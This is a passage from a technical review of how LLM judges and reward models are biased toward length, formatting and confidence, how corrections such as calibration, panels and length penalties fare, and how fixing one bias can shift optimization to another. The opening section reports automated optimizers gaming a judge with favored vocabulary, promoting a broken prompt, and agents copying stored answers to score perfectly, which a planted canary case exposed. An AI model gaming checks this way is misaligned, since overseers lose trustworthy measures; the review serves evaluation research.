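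In one case, the optimizer found that a judge gave credit for particular terms when grading explanations, so it changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with standard phrases full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding actual defects. Nobody had pointed the optimizer toward these terms, but using them was an easier way to raise the score than improving the analysis.

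In another failure, an optimizer replaced a code-rating judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the scoring program could no longer read the judge's output. The program silently recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. Because most of the reference ratings were near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt.

Wahi's remedy is a sequence of checks in which a language model can advise but cannot overrule a program. The program first checks that a proposed change makes only a few edits, adds few examples, contains no instruction to read files or run commands, and leaves the output format intact. It rejects any change that fails. A language model then reviews the change for problems that a program can't recognize, such as a rule that memorizes one test case. Finally, the system applies the change, reruns the tests, and reverses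 the change if the pass rate has fallen.

Over about 50 rounds, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The language-model reviewer had approved six of these, but they lowered the pass rate when tested, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

One of the 13 blocks came from a "canary", a test case that a system can't pass without cheating. In an early run on 47 contract cases, agents with access to the file system found stored answers, copied them and got a perfect score. The same system without file access scored 68.1%. The suite happened to contain a faulty case whose official answer made no sense, and the copying was discovered because the agents passed it. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

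These checks would not reliably have stopped the vocabulary trick. The change was small and well formed, and the test that decides whether to keep a change relies on the judge's verdicts on explanations, which the trick greatly improved. Holding back some cases for a final test wouldn't have exposed it either if the same judge graded them. A deterministic check can block shortcuts its author anticipated, but detecting a judge's preference for certain words requires a measure that doesn't depend on that judge, such as the precision figure that revealed the problem here.

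Most of Wahi's test suites had fewer than 20 cases, all the models came from one family, and each pass rate came from a single run, so the report is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they occur.

### Research that is hard to supervise

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had benchmarks to optimize, but much alignment research has no such measure. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that handing this work to AI agents could lead developers to trust an unsafe model, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, researchers may have to decide how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a model's behavior in the world.

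They argue that training makes such errors harder to find. An agent trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make errors that reviewers don't look for because no human researcher would make them. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

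Bowkis and colleagues also worry about errors shared by many results. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all depend on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. Agents that share weights and training data are more likely to produce results that depend on the same assumption. The same reasoning applies when one family of models designs a training method, approves its code and audits the result.

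Chen and colleagues reply that their setting avoids part of the problem, because benchmarks fixed in advance determine whether a method works. In the version they published through Anthropic, they make a stronger claim by contrasting "an objective benchmark" with "a fallible human". The more cautious wording is better, because a language model grades some of the benchmarks and all of the Petri audits. Their reply still has merit, since an agent that has to improve a measured behavior can't succeed just by writing a persuasive paper, and the hidden benchmarks would have exposed many of the methods that only fitted the visible ones.

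The reply doesn't cover how to choose benchmarks or interpret the results. Bowkis and colleagues describe optimization against alignment metrics as an early stage of automation, in which people still decide whether a higher score reflects safer behavior or a better exploit. The single-benchmark experiments show why that decision matters, since their scores looked excellent until someone ran other tests. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to open-ended research. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent the metrics too at a later stage, when a flaw in one metric would affect every method that other agents optimize against it.

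## Correcting the judge's score

Teams that depend on a judge can try to correct its scores. Nearly all tests of such corrections, including those below, use a fixed collection of answers, with nothing optimized against the judge. A correction that moves every method's average by the same amount can make scores much more accurate, but a search over methods will still pick the same winner.

### Answer order, rubrics and written reasoning

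Soumik's comparison is the broadest, covering nine strategies and five judges. The table shows how often the judges agreed with trusted preferences under four of those strategies. The first figure in each cell is for 400 ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The second is for about 200 pairs from LLMBar, an adversarial test in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

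| Judge | No correction | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning first | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
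| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |

On ordinary pairs, combining all three strategies raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini Flash's by 7.5. Both gains remain significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Agreement barely changed for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. Using only a rubric, which scores qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately, did little to raise any judge's agreement on these pairs.

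Judging each adversarial pair in both orders, and recording a tie when the verdicts disagreed, lowered agreement by 11.1 points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini Pro and 6.5 for Llama. One answer in each pair is better, so a tie counts as an error even when one of the two verdicts was right.

This harm matters less when the team compares methods. If a tie counts as half a win, judging in both orders gives each method nearly the same expected win rate as judging once in random order, with less noise. Judging in both orders changes the ranking systematically only if the team had been using a fixed order.

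A strategy can also improve agreement without reducing bias. The combined strategy gave Claude its best agreement on ordinary pairs, but Claude's bias toward Markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Asking for written reasoning alone reduced Claude's bias to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Training methods differ in how much formatting they produce, so this reduction could change their ranking. But a bias score of 0.49 still gives the formatted answer an advantage of about 1.1 logits, more than the 0.7 that reversed the ranking of two methods in the Rasch example.

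These strategies are meant to make judging more careful in general, but a prompt can also warn about specific biases. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation tool whose default prompt includes a short warning of this kind. With that prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash agreed with individual human votes at a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, against 0.16 with Arena-Hard's original prompt. GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.11 with both the tool's prompt and AlpacaEval's. The votes are noisy (the researchers' own relabeling agreed with them at only 0.2), and the prompts differ in more than the warning, so a modest reduction in one bias could easily go unnoticed.

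A team that knows the true outcomes of some cases can have a program rewrite the judge's rubric until its verdicts match those outcomes better. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a judge that decides whether an AI agent completed a customer-service task. On new cases, the rate at which the judge passed failed attempts fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. This could change how training methods rank, because some produce more fluent failures than others. But the whole difference came from three cases, and overall agreement with the known outcomes did not improve significantly.

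### Removing the effect of length

Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, first fit a regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, it is

$$\log\frac{P(m\text{ wins})}{P(b\text{ wins})} = (\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\text{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

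The first term is the general difference between the two models. In the second, $\ell$ is the length of an answer and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the judge's verdict follows length for this pair of models. The tanh function levels off, so making a long answer even longer adds little. The third term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline.

The second step sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win probability over all the instructions:

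$$\text{win rate} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

Suppose the models are equally good on some instruction, $m$'s answer is one standard deviation longer, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.8. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which raises $m$'s chance of winning from 50% to 65%.

This correction can change rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a raw win rate of 15.8%, compared with 34.9% for a Mistral model from the company Snorkel whose answers were more than twice as long. After correction, GPT-4 was slightly ahead, at 30.2% to 30.0%. The correction also reduced the effect of instructions to be brief or detailed. With these instructions, a GPT-4 Turbo model's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose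 from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite significant in a bootstrap test (p = 0.07).

A model's developer can exploit the correction by cutting its bad answers to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

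The formula also implies that the correction works poorly for a training method that lengthens every answer by about the same amount. The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing instructions where a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's with instructions where they aren't. For such a method, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression can't distinguish it from $\theta_m$. The penalty then makes the regression assign most of the advantage to the model's quality.

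The correction may remove some real quality from the score. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes the effect of length to how much information an answer contains, which it separates from qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length. A method that teaches a model to include useful detail could therefore lose credit for it. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression can control for other features, such as lists, if the team adds a term for each. To do this, the team has to know about each feature and be able to measure it.

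### Retraining or steering the judge

Developers with access to a judge's weights can train it to be less biased. Zhou and colleagues started from ordinary preference pairs and, for the style biases, had GPT-4o write more bad answers that contained subtle errors but had the feature the bias favors, such as a confident tone. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing the good answer. Its flip rate, the share of correct verdicts that a bias overturns, fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the extra bad answers reduced it only to 20.7%. For a reward model of the same size, the flip rate was 33.3% after ordinary training and 12.2% after training with the biased examples.

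The trained judges may have overcorrected. Most of the benchmark's style tests move a feature from the better answer to the worse one, so a judge that ignores the feature should be equally accurate before and after the move. The reward model's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 80.5%. In its training data, the added features had always come with bad answers, so it may have learned to penalize them. The rewriting may also have made some bad answers easier to recognize. This correction can change the ranking of methods, but a judge that penalizes headings would introduce a new error by favoring methods that produce plain text.

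The training lowered the judge's scores on other tests. On JudgeBench, a general test of judges, the Qwen judge scored 49.7% with the biased examples and 53.4% without them. When Zhou and colleagues used as many biased pairs as ordinary ones, agreement on another test, RMB, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

Another approach changes the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded these for pairs of inputs that differed only in a superficial cue, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. For each kind of cue, the activations differed in a consistent direction. Subtracting a multiple of that direction at one layer returned the judge's scores for answers with the cue to nearly what they had been without it. Moving the activations equally far in a random direction had less than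 a tenth of the effect. Using the direction for a different bias also worked much less well, so one adjustment won't fix every bias.

Xu and colleagues present this as a test of what causes the bias, not as a correction. In their experiment, they knew which answers contained the cue. Subtracting the same amount for every answer would probably shift all the scores and leave much of the difference between methods in place. To correct the ranking, a team would have to adjust only the affected answers. A simple detector built on the same directions could help identify them. On three benchmarks not used to build it, the detector ranked a judgment that a cue had distorted above one that was still fair 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text.

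### Panels of judges

A panel combines several judges' verdicts, usually by taking the majority vote or the average or median score. If the judges made independent errors, a large panel would almost always be right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a panel of nine judges from seven model families falls short of that ideal. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

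The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For $k$ judges with an average error correlation of $r$, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Nine judges are therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/r$, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of upper limit for judges that are equally accurate and equally correlated.

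The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, while nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, so their agreement is much less reassuring than it seems. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli found an effective panel size of 2.0 when judges chose the better of two answers, a task closer to their normal work.

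The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this task (71.8%) and better on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that the median of three or four judges had no clear advantage over the most accurate single judge on any of seven scoring tasks. The panel still beat the average of its members by about 4.5 points in Kohli's main test, so it is a reasonable choice for a team that can't tell which judge is best. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or combining their votes in other standard ways, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

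A panel of judges can change the ranking in a method search by averaging out biases that point in different directions. Soumik's five judges had length biases from −0.12 to +0.44, with an average of 0.18. Their formatting biases were all positive and averaged 0.53, so a panel of the same five would still strongly favor a method that adds headings. Google recommends running at least two different models and using their consensus to detect problems, as reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). That can reveal a bias that only one model has, but not a shared bias toward headings.

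### Calibrating the judge to human scores

The simplest calibration uses an anchor set, a fixed set of items with trusted human scores. The team has the judge score the set, calculates the average difference between its scores and the human scores, and subtracts that difference from all the judge's later scores. This method is a practical substitute for estimating severity with the full Rasch model.

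Sunkavalli tried this on the Portuguese essays. The typical error of the uncorrected judges was 191 points out of 1,000. Using ten anchor essays reduced it to 167 and using a hundred reduced it to 160, so most of the benefit came from the first ten. Stretching or compressing the scale as well reduced the error to 154. The remaining error was mostly disagreement about particular essays, which no single adjustment to the scale can fix.

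The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was much larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from the strictest of the inexpensive judges. Calibration with 100 anchors cut that share to 10%. But the share of essays wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong.

Subtracting a constant from one judge's scores or stretching the scale evenly can't change how the methods rank. Calibration affects the ranking when different versions of a judge scored different methods. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed the 133-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on average, with a typical error of 6.6 points in any one case.

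A team first has to notice that the judge has changed. Sunkavalli's 20-essay comparison reliably caught four of the five version changes and gave a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing had changed. Twenty essays are enough because both versions score the same ones, so differences in essay quality cancel out. The score changes for individual essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10 to 23 points.

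### Correcting each method with a small human sample

To remove a judge's bias toward one method, a team needs trusted scores for that method's own answers. Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of these with a large number of judge scores. If the judge scores $N$ answers from method $m$, and people score a random sample of $n$ answers from the same method that the judge also scores, the estimate of the method's quality is

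$$\hat Q_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i-S_i)$$

where $S$ is the judge's score and $H$ the human one. The first part is the usual average, and the second is the judge's average error on this method with its sign reversed. In the earlier example, the correction would lower the squared loss's score from 7.4 to about 7.1, below the baseline's 7.2, and the team would keep its old loss. Using one pooled correction for all the methods would only have lowered both scores by the same amount.

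Correcting the judge's score requires many human scores. If the judge and a person typically differ by 1.5 points on an answer, a team needs about 1,800 human scores per method before a true gap of 0.1 points between methods is twice its standard error. Few teams could collect that many for 100 candidates. A team can correct the scores of a few finalists, but by then the judge's bias may already have eliminated better methods. According to Kohli, Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that no such correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

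A cheaper approach is to learn the relationship between judge scores and trusted scores once, then reuse it. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a curve that converts each judge score into an expected trusted score. The curve never falls as the judge's score rises, and a second version also accounts for answer length. They learned it from one system's answers and applied it to five systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. With trusted labels for 5% of the data, the method ordered 99% of pairs of systems correctly at a fourteenth of the usual cost. Because the trusted labels came from GPT-5, the experiment shows how to calibrate a cheap judge to an expensive one but can't detect biases that the two share.

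This correction can change a ranking, because the curve may bend and the second version treats long and short answers differently. But it assumes that a given judge score, at a given length, corresponds to the same human score whichever system wrote the answer. Suppose people would give 7.8 to the baseline's answers that the judge scores 8. If a new method earns its 8s partly with headings, people might give those answers only 7.4, but the curve would still convert the 8s to 7.8.

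Landesberg and Narayan therefore test the curve separately on each system, using a small labeled sample to check whether its average error is zero. The curve passed for a copy of the original system, a stronger model and a system with a different prompt. It failed for a system they had deliberately made unhelpful, overestimating that system's quality by 0.31 (for scale, they give 0.72 as an example of a system's value). After such a failure, their procedure is to refit the curve with labels from the new system or to report no score for it.

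Passing this test with a small sample isn't strong evidence that a method is free of bias. With 50 human scores and the same typical difference of 1.5 points, the test would detect the 0.3-point bias toward the squared loss only about three times in ten.

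## Which corrections survive optimization

A correction can work perfectly on a fixed set of answers and fail once a model trains against the corrected score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can happen, and they show a case in training. They distinguish the audit data, the fixed answers on which a team measures or corrects a judge's bias, from the optimized outputs, which a model writes after training or selection against the judge. Bias substitution is the failure that occurs when correcting one bias moves optimization onto another feature that the judge also rewards.

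### How a corrected bias returns

Suppose a team suspects that its judge rewards length. It lists some measurable features, such as length and stated confidence, and fits a regression of the judge's scores on those features over the audit data. The coefficient $g$ for length is the judge's reliance on it, and the correction subtracts that part of the score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\cdot\text{length}(x,y)$$

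If the team reruns the regression on the same data after the correction, the coefficient for length is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. This is because a regression splits the scores into a weighted sum of the features plus a remainder uncorrelated with all of them, and the correction deletes the length term from that sum. Finding zero reliance on length in the audit data therefore shows only that the team did the subtraction correctly.

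A length coefficient estimated on audit answers can be different on other answers. Suppose a judge adds $0.05x^2$ points to an answer of $x$ hundred words. For audit answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, the bonuses are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.2 points per hundred words. Subtracting 0.2 points per hundred words leaves −0.15, −0.20 and −0.15, which have no linear trend. But if a training method produces answers of 500, 600 and 700 words, the corrected scores still contain bonuses of 0.25, 0.60 and 1.05. Each extra hundred words still adds about 0.4 points, twice the rate that the team removed.

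A correction can also cause problems when the bias is linear, because features tend to occur together. Hedged answers are often longer, since expressing doubt takes words. A judge that rewards both length and confidence penalizes a hedged answer for its doubt but restores some of those points for its length. Once the team removes the reward for length, hedging only lowers the score, so the model learns to hedge less, even though the correction adjusted only for length.

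If training is ideal, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, removing a reliance of $g$ on length changes the average of another feature by $-gc/\beta$, where $c$ is that feature's correlation with length in the starting model's answers. With $g = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, average confidence rises by half a standard deviation. If longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.3, the same correction lowers average quality by 0.3 standard deviations.

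### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two models trained in the same way, one on the original score and one on the corrected score. They look at how true quality and every other spurious feature change. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to quality once the remaining features are fixed.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
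|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

Success with side effects is easy to mistake for plain success, because removing one bias helps more than the other bias hurts. Overcorrection has two possible causes. The team may have subtracted too much, in which case a weaker correction will work. Or the feature may carry real information, as length does when readers want detail, and then no strength of correction helps. Lamparth and colleagues suggest distinguishing these causes by training with several fractions of the correction and checking whether any improves on the uncorrected score.

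A correction's success can also depend on whether people or a language model labeled the audit data. Length corrections fitted to the two sets of preferences may subtract different amounts, and only one may succeed.

### What scores on audit data can't reveal

The paper's first theorem is that no score computed on audit data can reliably distinguish between success, success with side effects, bias substitution and overcorrection. This applies to accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them, even if the team knows the true quality of every audit answer.

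The proof constructs four cases that look identical on the audit data. Each answer has three features, which we can call length, confidence and substance. True quality is substance alone, the judge's score is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. In the audit data the features are uncorrelated. The cases differ only in the starting model, and specifically in how length correlates with the other two features in that model's answers. With $\beta = 1$, the formula above gives these changes:

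| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with substance | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same judge, correction and audit answers, so any calculation that uses only those gives the same result in every row. Adding more test questions or tracking more features doesn't help if the answers still come from the audit data.

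An exception is when the audit answers come from the starting model itself and the team knows $\beta$. The team can then estimate what training would produce by weighting each answer in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. This estimate becomes unreliable under strong optimization, because the starting model rarely writes the answers that would come to dominate.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but audit scores can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models of varying accuracy. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation with the outcome of 0.75 when they picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when they supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. Correlations of this size are high enough to discard a bad judge but not to certify a correction.

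Accuracy and win rates also fail to detect changes in the scale of the scores, because they depend only on which answer scores higher. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if $\beta$ had doubled. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a corrected run may differ from the original partly because optimization became weaker or stronger. A team can check for this by comparing the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction.

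According to the second theorem, measurements on the optimized outputs of both models are enough to determine the outcome of a correction, because the outcomes are defined by the changes in average quality and in the other spurious features. In practice, this requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features, and no team has a complete list. A team can therefore establish at most that the correction caused no substitution among the features it measured.

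### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length correction in 12 training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions that models answer in their own words, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On TriviaQA, the models also stated how confident they were.

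| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the stronger penalty, answers became shorter and MMLU showed no loss of academic knowledge, but the model got many more factual questions wrong and was slightly more confident in its answers. A team that checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty is responsible.

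The fall in accuracy is large, but its size is uncertain with only four seeds (the 95% interval for the last figure runs from 0.29 to 0.52). It is less clear that optimization shifted to confidence, because stated confidence rose by only four points and Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether this reward model gives higher scores to confident answers. They rely on other studies in which reward models did so and penalized hedged answers. If confidence rose merely as a by-product, the case would be closer to overcorrection, but the damage still would not show in the audit data.

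The strength of the penalty also matters. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the setup capped them at 256. The weaker penalty brought answers back to about their original length, with a loss of accuracy within the margin of error. Accuracy clearly fell when a stronger penalty pushed answers well below their original length.

After a correction blocks one exploit, the problem that appears next can vary. Lamparth and colleagues point to work by Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of length penalty to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments on worthless answers to mathematics problems. In four runs, they added a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer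 the judge would have accepted. In three of those runs, the model went on to exploit another kind, which they had predicted before training from how often the model wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. A team may therefore be able to predict the next exploit, but only by sampling from the model it is about to train.

### Two published corrections retested

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two length corrections on five reward models. The first, by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. The second, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones and removes it. The second correction performed better, and three people worked on both it and the retest.

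A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, once with the correction and once without. No model was trained in this test. The length-adjusted win rates below compare the corrected choice with the uncorrected one on AlpacaEval prompts, so 50% means no difference. The last three columns give the share of chosen answers that were right on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

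| Reward model | Win rate, curve | Win rate, activations | GSM8K, uncorrected | GSM8K, curve | GSM8K, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench 2 | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

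On AlpacaEval, the curve significantly improved the choices of two reward models, worsened those of two and made no clear difference to the fifth. Removing the activation direction improved four and worsened one. Most of these effects were small. Both corrections worsened the only reward model that had not originally preferred longer answers to these prompts, and so had no such preference to remove.

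The audit score did not reflect these differences. Across all answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, the curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model that picks the best of 64 answers compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the reward models switched from preferring longer answers to preferring shorter ones. On the mathematics problems, all five ended up preferring longer answers. The curve had removed the tendency of some prompts to get both long answers and high scores, a tendency that does not affect which answer is picked.

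Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish a clear success. Five of the methods, including the two above, lowered true quality in at least one setting. Another of the five, balancing the training data by length, cut a reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6% on a dataset where guessing gives 50%. Twelve more papers reported better quality after optimization but did not track enough other features to rule out side effects, and the remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on quality.

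The methods may still have worked despite the missing evidence, and some of the gains were large. One of the twelve, a method that adds deliberately mismatched answers to the training data, raised a length-adjusted win rate from 33% to 52% while making answers shorter. But none of the 30 papers measured confidence after optimization, so a change like the one in the Llama experiment would have gone undetected.

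### Corrections in a search over methods

No experiment has tested bias substitution in a search over training methods, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. In the first theorem, only the starting model varies, and that is enough to turn success into failure. A method search varies the loss, the data or the reward, and length, confidence and quality are related differently in each candidate's optimized outputs. A correction that works on the baseline's answers may therefore fail on a new method's, so the team has to check it again on each finalist.

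Substitution can occur even if the judge only ranks finished models and isn't used in training. For example, the earlier selection model can be applied late in a search of 100 methods, with standard deviations of 0.3 for quality and 0.5 for noise. In this example, the judge has two biases unrelated to quality, one toward length with a standard deviation of 0.4 across methods and one toward confidence with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows what happens to the winner if the team removes the length bias completely.

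| Length and confidence across methods | Correction | Winner's real gain | Winner's gain from bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | None | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Unrelated | Length bias removed | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Opposed (correlation −0.8) | None | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Opposed (correlation −0.8) | Length bias removed | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Correcting one of the judge's biases is well worth doing when answer length and hedging are unrelated across the candidate methods. But if methods that lengthen answers also make them more hedged, the judge's two biases largely cancel out, so removing one makes the judge more biased and the selected method slightly worse. To tell which case applies, the team has to look at how the two features vary across the candidates, because the baseline's answers alone don't show this.

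### Verdicts on single-judge corrections

Most of the direct evidence on whether corrections survive optimization comes from reward models and from trained models with at most 8 billion parameters. Prompted judges built on current frontier models may behave differently. Some of the verdicts below don't depend on those experiments, because they follow from how the correction works.

Randomizing the order in which the judge sees responses still works under optimization, because no training method can influence that order. The same is true of judging in both orders, keeping earlier scores out of the judge's prompt, and fixing the rubric and score labels. These measures don't correct a judge's preference for something in the text itself.

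**Severity adjustment.** Adding the same amount to every answer's score is also safe, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. In the formula for ideal training, a constant added to $r$ multiplies every answer's term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. For the same reason, the adjustment rarely changes which method wins, except when different judges or versions scored different methods. Stretching the scale is less safe if the judge supplies the reward, because it has the same effect as changing $\beta$.

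Corrections for a single feature, such as length penalties and length-adjusted win rates, are fragile. They improved the choice in several of the retested cases, but a team can't know in advance whether they will. It is safer to rank the finalists with and without the adjustment and to test further if the winner changes. Correcting for several features at once leaves fewer features for optimization to exploit but doesn't remove the problem, since the team still estimates every coefficient on audit data.

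**Retrained and calibrated judges.** A judge retrained on biased examples, or a curve that converts its scores to human ones, has the same weakness when the examples predate the method under test. Retraining on fresh outputs should help. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate computer interfaces, describes a system that trains its reward model on the current model's attempts, so the training data better matches the outputs being scored. The survey describes keeping a judge reliable under sustained optimization as a problem that is still open.

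Having people score each finalist is the correction that holds up best, because they score the outputs that optimization produced. But people have biases too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that people miss more factual errors in assertive text. If optimization has shifted toward confident wording, a hurried rater may also reward it.

### Panels and ensembles under optimization

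To exploit a panel of judges, a model has to find something that works on most of them at once. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied this with ensembles of reward models. The ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But several exploits remained. For example, models trained to summarize posts still wrote longer summaries, because every member of the ensemble rewarded length.

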